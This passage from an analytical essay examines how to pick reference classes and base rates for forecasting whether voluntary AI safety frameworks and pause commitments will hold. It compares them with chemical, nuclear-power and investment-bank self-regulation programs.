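# Choosing Reference Classes to Predict Whether Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Hold

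## What is being forecast, and what a reference class is

An AI company's safety framework lists dangerous abilities its models might acquire and the safeguards the company will put in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Most frameworks also contain a pause clause, under which the company will stop or delay if the safeguards aren't ready. No law required these frameworks when companies began writing them in 2023, so they are voluntary commitments that the company can withdraw. Anyone who plans around such a commitment, such as a regulator deciding whether to legislate or a rival deciding whether to match it, needs to estimate how long it will last. A natural way to do this is to look at how similar commitments fared, though people disagree a good deal about which ones are similar.

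Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A forecaster reading that promise on the day it appeared might have been asked how likely it was to stand three years later. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, but one outcome can't show what the right probability was in 2023. Two forecasters who answered 70% and 20% could both have reasoned well from the evidence they had.

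The AI industry's only joint safety promises to the US government were then two months old. Seven companies had given the White House voluntary commitments on testing, security and openness. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had not explained how test results would affect a decision to release a model, and thought it unclear how much force such promises would have without legislation behind them. A forecaster who wanted a longer record had to look outside AI.

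### How a safety framework works

Frameworks have an if-then structure. If a model reaches a stated level of ability (the capability threshold), then the company must have stated protections in place (the required safeguards). Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2.

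A model reaches Level 3, for example, if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what search engines and textbooks already offer, or if it scores 50% on a list of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had to have expert testers try hard to get help from it with causing a catastrophe, and the testers had to fail.

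Anthropic would test for level 3 every three months, and also each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning while the model was still roughly a sixfold increase in computing power short of the real danger line. Because that buffer is larger than the fourfold increase allowed between tests, a model that was clearly safe at one test shouldn't cross the line before the next, provided that Anthropic estimated the buffer correctly.

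Under the policy, Anthropic would stop training and investigate if a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready. The investigation had two main possible outcomes. If the investigators decided that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new test, amend the policy and resume training. If they decided that the model really was close to the capability threshold, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed.

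Anthropic could also revise the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body of trustees that helps choose the board), but it had to publish any change before acting on it. It left open the possibility of loosening the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe.

A company can avoid a pause clause by refusing to pause, which everybody would notice. It can also move the threshold, redefine the safeguard, conclude that the test was too cautious, or amend the clause by the proper procedure. A forecast that considers only open refusal will overestimate the chance that the commitment holds.

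METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Nine of the companies had stated conditions for halting a release, eight for halting development, and six for both. Only Cohere had stated neither. Some of the language is much firmer than the rest. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and nothing can reduce the risk, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

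Many of these documents trace back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. Under the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, each company had to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The company had to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and set out what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, it undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company assesses for itself whether the remaining risk is below the threshold, and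 each may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. Ten of the original sixteen appear on METR's list.

### What pushes against the promise

A company loses most by pausing when its rivals don't pause. As Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic eventually argued that the level of risk depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that stops alone lets less careful firms take the lead and loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter, at least about measuring risk. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous too.

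Financial pressure works in the same direction. *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (The Star, 2024) reports that technology firms put billions of dollars into their own models after ChatGPT's success in 2022, and investors on that scale expect a next model. Anthropic seems to have foreseen this problem, because it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also foresaw trouble with customers, so its partners would keep access to existing models during a pause, though this would help less if a competitor were offering something better. Governments encourage both safety and innovation, and the agenda of the Seoul summit that produced the safety commitments also included how governments could spur innovation.

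A policy can also put pressure on the testing itself, because a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers expensive safeguards or a halt. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy. When it announced the policy, however, Anthropic argued that the threat of a pause gives a company a direct incentive to solve its safety problems, because solving them lets it keep scaling.

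### Base rates and the outside view

Psychologists have found that people who forecast by weighing the details of a case, such as those pressures, tend to be overconfident. They recommend starting with how similar cases turned out.

A reference class is a set of past cases similar to the one being forecast, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. If a hundred firms made comparable promises and thirty still stood by them after three years, the base rate for keeping such a promise that long is 30%. Forecasting from the base rate is called taking the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which is based on the particulars of the case.

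*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that illustrates the difference. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and the members each wrote down how long the job would take. Their guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert, who had known the figures but hadn't used them when guessing, said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had all taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

 

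*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains why the inside view misleads even careful people. A builder finishes on time only if there is no strike, no late delivery and no freak weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and people are bad at combining such chances intuitively. Similarly, if any of six events would undo a pledge, and each independently has a 10% chance of happening, the pledge survives with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

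Their procedure adjusts an intuitive estimate in five steps: choose a reference class, find the average and spread of its outcomes, make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judge how well such intuitions predict outcomes, and move the estimate toward the class average, further the less predictive such intuitions are. In their example, books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. Shown two manuscripts, the editor could pick the better seller 80% of the time. This gives a predictability score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and a corrected forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

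This rule can also be applied to a pledge. In an invented example, the base rate is 30%, the forecaster has read the policy and feels 80% confident, and the predictability score is 0.4. The corrected forecast is 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 50%. With a different class whose base rate is 60%, it is 68%. The less insight the forecaster has into the particular case, the more the forecast depends on the class. The rule is meant for quantities such as sales, so it is only a rough guide for a probability. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

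Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a practical method. For the British Department for Transport, he and the consultancy Cowi grouped past projects into classes and worked out how much to add to a new project's budget. The road class had 172 completed projects. To keep the risk of an overrun to 20%, planners should add 32% to a road budget and 57% to a rail budget.

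In 2004 the consultants Ove Arup used these figures to review a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million, or about £320 million with their own allowance for risk. Ove Arup applied the rail figure and got £400 million. Had they classed the tram as a road scheme, the same calculation would have given about £337 million, and the promoters' estimate would have looked only slightly optimistic. Similar projects can fall into different classes, since guided buses on wheels count as roads and guided buses on tracks count as rail.

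Flyvbjerg asks for a class broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable. He concedes that this is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes with no precedent, and both problems matter for AI. But Kahneman and Tversky noticed that rephrasing a question can sometimes make comparison possible. For example, the percentage by which projects overran their budgets is easy to compare across two technologies, even when their development costs can't be compared. Likewise, "will Anthropic pause?" looks unique, but we can ask instead how often firms keep promises that cost them sales.

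### The reference class problem

The rephrasing helps only if somebody can say which firms and promises to count. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn pointed out that every individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Anthropic's promise can be classed as one made by an AI company, by a young firm dependent on investors, by a firm in an industry that feared regulation, or by a firm that had written its own amendment procedure. Each description fits a different set of past cases, and each set may have a different base rate.

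In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach considered how to estimate the chance of death for a man of forty who has tuberculosis. The estimate could come from the figures for men of forty or from those for people with tuberculosis. He proposed using "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics", in a passage that *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces.

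A narrow reference class works for insurers, who have thousands of deaths to count, but it works badly when it holds only three cases. Suppose two of three closely similar pledges survived. The observed rate is 67%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%, which excludes almost nothing. With 200 survivors out of 300, the interval would be about 61% to 72%. So the forecaster widens the class to get more cases, but each widening adds pledges less like Anthropic's. Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine where to stop, because it doesn't specify how many cases make statistics "reliable".

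Candidate reference classes can overlap without either containing the other, as do pledges by technology firms and pledges made under threat of regulation. Philosophers following Reichenbach have widely held that good figures for two such classes support no conclusion if there are none for their overlap. Thorn disputes this in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, arguing that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often possible. In *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, Thorn (2017) makes a related case for using precise figures about a broad class to estimate the frequency in a narrower class within it. If that's right, having little data on AI pledges is no reason to discard more plentiful data from elsewhere, though the forecaster still has to decide which broad classes are relevant.

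Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid the problem. In his view, it affects every theory of probability informative enough to constrain how people reason and decide. A theory that lets a forecaster believe 20% or 70% at will avoids the problem but offers no guidance. Hájek thinks part of the puzzle goes away once every probability is understood as conditional. The man's chance of death given his age and his chance given his illness are then two different quantities, and both can be correct. The forecaster still has to decide which one to act on.

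### Four tests of whether a promise held

Even a forecaster with the perfect reference class would still need to know what counts as success. Suppose a company called Larkfield promises not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until an outside laboratory has approved the model's filters. To prepare, it builds filters it would not otherwise have built. A year later, it develops such a model. The laboratory needs four months to review the filters, and a rival is about to release a comparable model. Larkfield amends its framework to replace "an outside laboratory" with "qualified reviewers", appoints two of its own staff, gets their approval and releases the model on schedule. The filters stop some dangerous requests.

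| Test | A commitment holds if | Larkfield's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | nobody has removed or weakened its text | Fails |
| Compliance | the firm did what the text in force required | Passes |
| Restraint | the firm accepted a real cost or delay for safety when pressed | Fails |
| Effect | harm or risk was lower than it would have been without the commitment | Passes |

If Larkfield instead waits the four months, some of these reverse, and it passes on wording, compliance and restraint. But if the rival releases an unfiltered model in the meantime, and everyone who wants dangerous help uses that model, the delay may not have reduced the harm at all.

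The wording test is the easiest to apply, since anyone can compare two versions of a document, but it still takes judgment. In an October 2024 entry in its public policy log, Anthropic (2026) admitted to finishing a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, a small failure of compliance. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic justified as a way to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. A strict reader would still call that a weakening. Williams and Freund note that people also disagree about how strong the original pause promise was. A reader who thinks it was always conditional will see less of a break in its removal.

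Restraint poses a different difficulty, because a firm can show it only when a pledge comes under pressure. If twelve of twenty pledges never came under pressure and two of the other eight held, counting the untested pledges as kept gives a rate of 70%, and leaving them out gives 25%. Both rates are accurate. Williams and Freund write that they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause in practice, so they expected restraint to fail even while the promise still passed the wording test.

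To show that a promise had an effect, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Larkfield's filters count as an effect of the promise only if Larkfield wouldn't have built them anyway. Nobody can observe that directly, so the nearest substitute is to compare firms that made a promise with similar firms that didn't.

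## The case for chemicals and nuclear power as the model

People who expect AI safety commitments to last can point to the American chemical and nuclear power industries, which each organized themselves after a disaster and stayed organized. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, the main trade association of American chemical companies adopted a joint program called Responsible Care, which still exists. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The country's nuclear utilities then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at all their nuclear plants. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, as Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026).

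Supporters of the comparison attribute this staying power to shared exposure, meaning that one firm's accident damages every firm in the industry. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how chemical companies discovered this exposure. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls also showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A spotless record therefore wasn't enough to protect a company's reputation. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes similar exposure in nuclear power and considers self-regulation there a surprising success.

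Several people have recently proposed something similar for AI. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece from October 2026, calls the largest AI firms "hostages of one another" and recommends that they follow the nuclear industry's example before a serious accident costs them their credibility. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drew lessons from nuclear power and aviation for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. They argue that such a body can put the companies' own expertise and resources to work on emerging risks. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, wants AI companies to insure one another, so that each has money at stake in the others' safety. (Outside AI, the legal scholar Saule Omarova has proposed the nuclear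 model for banks.)

A forecaster who accepts this comparison would see today's safety frameworks as an early version of a joint program and expect them to get stricter after the first bad accident. AI also looks like the sort of industry that would form such a program. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and governments see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

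### What chemical companies promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 member companies and made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, emergency planning with neighbors, transport, and what customers did with the products.

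King and Lenox point out that these codes set standards for a company's practices but not for its emissions. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much. A company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by starting a program to use less paper in its offices.

Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form and sent it to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can go in punishing each other. It relied instead on embarrassment and persuasion, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It held thousands of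 meetings a year where the better companies could find the laggards and pressure them to improve.

### Did members pollute less?

Only about a tenth of American chemical firms belonged to the association, so King and Lenox could compare firms that had made the promise with firms that hadn't. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It included 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because members were large, they owned roughly a third of the facilities.

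Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They counted a firm as improving if its score got better from one year to the next.

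Members improved more slowly than non-members. That result was statistically significant in the main analysis, but it disappeared when King and Lenox added fixed effects, which give every firm or facility its own baseline. With fixed effects, the estimated effect of membership depends only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that Responsible Care had made members worse, though they were more confident that it hadn't made them better.

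The industry's overall toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and they fell faster after the program began. But the speedup came from non-members, while members kept cutting emissions at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest a reading more favorable to the program, that it may have drawn outside attention to the companies that hadn't joined. They also considered whether members had reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

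Companies also chose whether to join, and whatever made them join could have affected their pollution too. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but have no other connection to how much a given plant pollutes. This helps separate the effect of membership from the reasons for it. With data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% on average, so by their estimate the program failed the effect test.

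The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a better result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* found that Responsible Care reduced accidents that caused at least one death or three hospitalizations. This makes some sense if shared exposure drives these programs, because a publicized explosion hurts every chemical company, while slightly higher emissions may hurt none of them. AI safety frameworks are mostly about catastrophes, so the accident result may be more relevant to them than the pollution studies, which people usually have in mind when they cite Responsible Care as a failure.

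The program also changed. By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. The industry pointed this out when Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings. Certification by outsiders later became compulsory. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) objected that the whole academic debate relied on the program as it was before these changes. So the bad results apply to companies that graded themselves, and a forecaster shouldn't assume they carry over to a certified program.

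An improvement under certification would also be easy to misread. If the dirtiest companies leave because they can't pass, the average member gets cleaner even though no plant has changed. King is still fairly optimistic. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

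### Why the promise attracted the wrong firms

King and Lenox blame two problems for the poor results. One is adverse selection, in which a scheme disproportionately attracts poor performers. Outsiders already struggled to tell clean chemical companies from dirty ones, and membership made it even harder. Membership also gave companies a defense after an accident, since they could say they had followed accepted practice. Both benefits were most useful to poor performers.

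The data fit this explanation. Firms that polluted heavily for their size and line of business were more likely to be members in 1990, and so were firms in dirtier lines of business. But large firms and firms with well-known names also joined more often, and they had honest reasons to care about the industry's reputation. King and Lenox found no sign that the membership got worse over the following six years, either because more dirty firms joined or because clean firms left to avoid being associated with them.

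AI frameworks could have the same problem. METR's list includes both Meta's framework, which is firmly worded, and xAI's, which is worded much more loosely, so someone who knows only that a company has published a framework knows very little about the framework itself.

The other problem is shirking. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, and a firm that bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness has less reason to be careful. It can free-ride on the reputation that other firms' efforts maintain.

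The incentive to free-ride depends on the number of firms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety measure costs one company $10 million and is worth $50 million to the industry's reputation, shared equally. With 160 companies, the one that pays gets back about $0.3 million, so it won't act. With four companies, it gets back $12.5 million and will act even if the others do nothing. That's encouraging for AI if only three or four developers matter. With the twelve companies on METR's list, it gets back only $4.2 million, so it would again do better financially by free-riding.

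### How the nuclear institute polices a plant

INPO was designed with much less trust in its members. Its procedure is easiest to see in the case of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, because a confidential letter about the plant ended up in the public files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote it to the board of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, and Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC.

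The procedure starts with an inspection. A team that includes people from other utilities visits the plant, watches the staff at work and compares what it sees with written objectives. It also checks whether problems from earlier visits remain. In December 1984, inspectors at Peach Bottom found that performance was declining and that supervisors were unwilling to confront people who broke the rules.

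INPO then presents the results to the utility's chief executive in person, at an "exit meeting", and gives the plant an overall rating. In January 1986 it put Peach Bottom in category 5, the lowest. Pate had already written to the chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". A low rating also brings more visits, so INPO sent a smaller team back that April to check on progress and brought the next full inspection forward.

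Both industries have also used peer pressure. Once a year, INPO gathers the nuclear industry's chief executives in a closed session and shows them a ranking of the plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. The executives whose plants rank lowest are in the room when their colleagues see the ranking. The chemical association also tried to embarrass its laggards, but it relied on grades that the companies had given themselves.

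Insurance also puts financial pressure on reactor operators. Philadelphia Electric's insurer had made coverage conditional on receiving every inspection report from INPO. Camacho describes how insurers still use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, if one operator has a major accident, all the others can owe an extra premium to help pay for it. In Reddy's view, this gives each operator a stake in how safely the others behave.

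The NRC is the legal backstop to INPO's voluntary scheme because it can shut a plant down. A legal backstop here means a law or regulator that backs a voluntary scheme by punishing failure. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally keeps its reports confidential, but King and Lenox mention two occasions when it showed its assessment to the NRC. The NRC then did its own inspection each time, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

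### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO pressed the company for more than two years, but it was not enough. The company's managers were defensive at the exit meetings. They wrote improvement plans, and the rating rose to category 4 in late 1986. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift.

Witnesses in the company's internal investigation also described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody in it was asleep. INPO's inspectors had repeatedly criticized supervision at the plant, but it was six engineers from General Electric, hired by the company to make the operators more professional, who exposed the misconduct. They went to the NRC after complaining to management without success.

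INPO was more effective once the plant had closed. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's directors that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that its improvements were unlikely to last because senior management hadn't changed. The inspectors returned in September and put the plant back in category 5. In the January 1988 letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned about three weeks later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

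The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of the largest fine in the NRC's history.

Peers did bring down a negligent management, as people who favor the nuclear model tend to emphasize, but only after the regulator had closed the plant and 27 months had passed since the inspectors first found performance declining. An AI company could release several generations of models while ignoring its peers for that long.

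### Did the nuclear program make plants safer?

INPO has probably made nuclear power safer, but it's hard to prove. Camacho notes that the United States hasn't had a nuclear accident since INPO began. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, credits INPO for today's high levels of safety and told Camacho that its inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled INPO's effect in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Unexpected shutdowns aren't accidents, but they're often a sign that something has gone wrong, and they happen often enough to count.

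The absence of accidents is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because severe accidents are rare anyway. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the Commission itself had put the chance of another severe accident in the next twenty years at about 50-50. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of getting from 1985 to 2026 without one would be 0.5^(41/20), or about 24%.

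King and Lenox compared Responsible Care members with non-members, but no one can do the same for INPO because every utility joined. The National Academies describe how, after Three Mile Island, the NRC paid for research on how utilities managed their plants and considered stricter rules in the same years that the industry was organizing itself. Better training could therefore have come from INPO, fear of the NRC, or the accident itself. Utilities also had a financial reason to improve, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million today.

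A successful voluntary program can also weaken the government regulation that backs it up. POGO, a watchdog group, complained in 1996 that the NRC had left the industry to regulate itself. Thirty years later, Nieh has cited the strength of the industry's safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections.

Still, the two programs have different results on the tests. Responsible Care passes the wording test if the 2002 codes were no weaker than the ones they replaced, but it does badly on the effect test, at least for pollution. INPO has kept its whole membership and its inspections for over four decades, and it probably also reduced risk.

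Neither program provides much evidence about restraint, which is what companies promise in a pause clause. Chemical companies never promised to stop making a product, and utilities never promised to shut down a reactor when INPO gave it a low rating. Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after its first category 5 rating, until the government closed it. Both programs are therefore better evidence that AI companies will keep publishing frameworks and testing models than that any company will stop training a model.

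### The objection from competition

In the 1980s most American utilities had a territory to themselves. A utility that closed a reactor had to buy replacement power, but it didn't lose customers to a competitor, whereas an AI company's customers can switch in an afternoon. An essay in Lawfare puts competition among the labs first on its list of problems that any AI regulatory body would face. Rees, who admired INPO, also thought it had benefited from the small number of companies and from regulation that limited competition between them.

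Nuclear operators were hostages of each other. One operator's accident would hurt the others, so each had a reason to restrain careless operators. Bhardwaj worries about an accident that harms the whole AI industry, but begins with a different danger, that when one firm pushes ahead recklessly, the others "may feel compelled to follow". That gives each firm a reason to be careless too. AI companies are exposed to each other in both ways, but the nuclear record is evidence only about how companies respond to the risk of another's accident.

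Defenders of the comparison can reasonably reply that chemical companies competed for customers throughout and have still kept a joint program going since 1989. From the late 1990s, some US states let power generators compete, and INPO didn't lose its members. So competition doesn't seem to make companies abandon a common program, though it may make them put less effort into it. Shared exposure can also be created on purpose. Under Dattani's plan, a careless AI company would cost its rivals money through their common insurer, much as an operator's accident would under the Price-Anderson Act.

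INPO now faces something closer to the AI industry's situation, and the early signs are mixed. Dozens of companies, many of them founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Of the nine in a federal pilot program, which aimed to have reactors running by 4 July 2026, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that such firms are trying to make money and will question anything that doesn't contribute to profits. But most of them have never built a reactor, one more hoped to join within the year, and insurers may push the others to join later. If they stay out even when they have reactors running, it will be much harder to argue that the nuclear case is a reason for optimism about AI.

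The reply also depends on voluntary commitments having a backstop. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that a new AI industry accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have looked outside chemicals and nuclear power for a model. They are exploring a standards body modeled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

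| | Responsible Care in the US | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Bhopal, 1984 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| Began | October 1989 | 1979 |
| Age in late 2026 | 37 years | About 47 years |
| Outside checks | None required at first; compulsory certification came after 2001 | Inspections by INPO and people from other utilities |
| Outcome | Members improved more slowly than non-members, 1987–1996; membership raised pollution by about 16%, 1988–2001, but reduced serious accidents | Fewer unexpected shutdowns; no US nuclear accident since it began, though nobody can say how much of that is due to INPO |

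## The case for finance as the model

A bank can often earn more, at least for a while, by taking more risk, whereas a nuclear operator gains little from running a more dangerous plant beyond what it saves on precautions. Omarova (2011), in *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, treats this as a basic difference between finance and the chemical and nuclear industries, which organized themselves after Bhopal and Three Mile Island. AI is closer to finance here, because a more capable model is worth more to its developer and is also more likely to cross a dangerous threshold. People who expect AI safety commitments to fail under pressure can therefore argue that banks are the better comparison.

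The two industries are alike in other ways. When a big bank fails, much of the loss falls on taxpayers and on workers who never shared in the profits, and an AI catastrophe would also mostly hurt outsiders. Financial products change faster than the rules for them. Regulators struggle to judge a complicated portfolio from outside, so they rely on the bank's mathematical models of what it could lose, much as anyone overseeing an AI company relies heavily on the company's own tests. Omarova adds that danger in finance builds up in good times, when confidence is high and nobody wants to hold back. She quotes John Mack, who ran Morgan Stanley during the 2008 crisis: "We cannot control ourselves."

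### Voluntary supervision of the investment banks

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the brokerage arms of the big investment banks but not their parent companies. It offered to supervise whole groups under a voluntary scheme, the Consolidated Supervised Entities program, and Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. No law required the parent companies to meet group-wide standards for capital or liquidity, as SEC chairman Christopher Cox pointed out in May 2008.

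Each firm agreed to let the SEC examine the books of the whole group, to report regularly on its finances and to keep documented risk controls. It also had to hold capital equal to at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and enough cash and easily sold securities to survive a year without unsecured loans. In return, its brokerage arm could calculate its required capital with its own mathematical models, which was more favorable than using the SEC's standard formula. The firms also joined to avoid restrictions in Europe, which a European Union directive imposed unless they could show that an American regulator supervised the entire group.

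Bear Stearns was the first to fail. Rumors about its finances spread in the week of 10 March 2008, lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral, and by Sunday it had agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan. The SEC Inspector General's audit, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), found that the firm had complied with the program's capital and liquidity requirements the whole time. In early March it had $21 billion in liquid assets, against a requirement of $5 billion.

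The requirements were designed for a liquidity crisis that would last a year, during which lenders would still accept good collateral. The real crisis took a week, and the collateral didn't help. Bear Stearns had apparently seen the problem coming, because in late 2006 it was already developing its own 60-day test and trying to line up guaranteed credit.

The SEC's staff had seen warning signs too. They knew that Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings had grown for years and exceeded its internal limits, that its risk managers sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and that it hadn't reviewed its mortgage models on time. But they made no effort to limit those holdings. The inspector general's outside expert found no evidence that they had pressed the firm to raise more capital before March 2008. They acted as though they had no mandate to do so while its capital ratio stayed above 10%.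 The program set no limit on borrowing relative to capital, and the firm's assets were about 33 times its capital. The SEC had also admitted four of the five firms to the program before it finished inspecting them.

The audit didn't try to establish what caused the collapse. Cox blamed a sudden loss of confidence, while a former head of the responsible SEC division blamed too little capital and too much debt. Cox closed the program on 26 September 2008, the day after the audit came out. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, Cox (2008) wrote that the past six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the firms' freedom to leave had weakened the program's perceived mandate. By then he had almost no firms left to supervise, because Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and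 Morgan Stanley were moving under Federal Reserve supervision.

Bear Stearns passed the compliance test in the week it collapsed. An AI company could also follow its framework exactly and still cause a disaster, for example if the framework wrongly assumed that dangerous abilities would appear gradually enough for scheduled tests to catch them. The bank program therefore gives us reason to worry about what commitments require at least as much as about whether firms keep them.

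### The banks' climate alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is a closer match for an AI safety framework because its members promised to restrain their own business. The UN Environment Programme's finance initiative (UNEP FI) announced the alliance on 21 April 2021 in *43 banks launch Net-Zero Banking Alliance*. In the alliance's *Commitment Statement* (2021), each bank pledged to cut the emissions it financed through loans and investments to net zero by 2050, on a path consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

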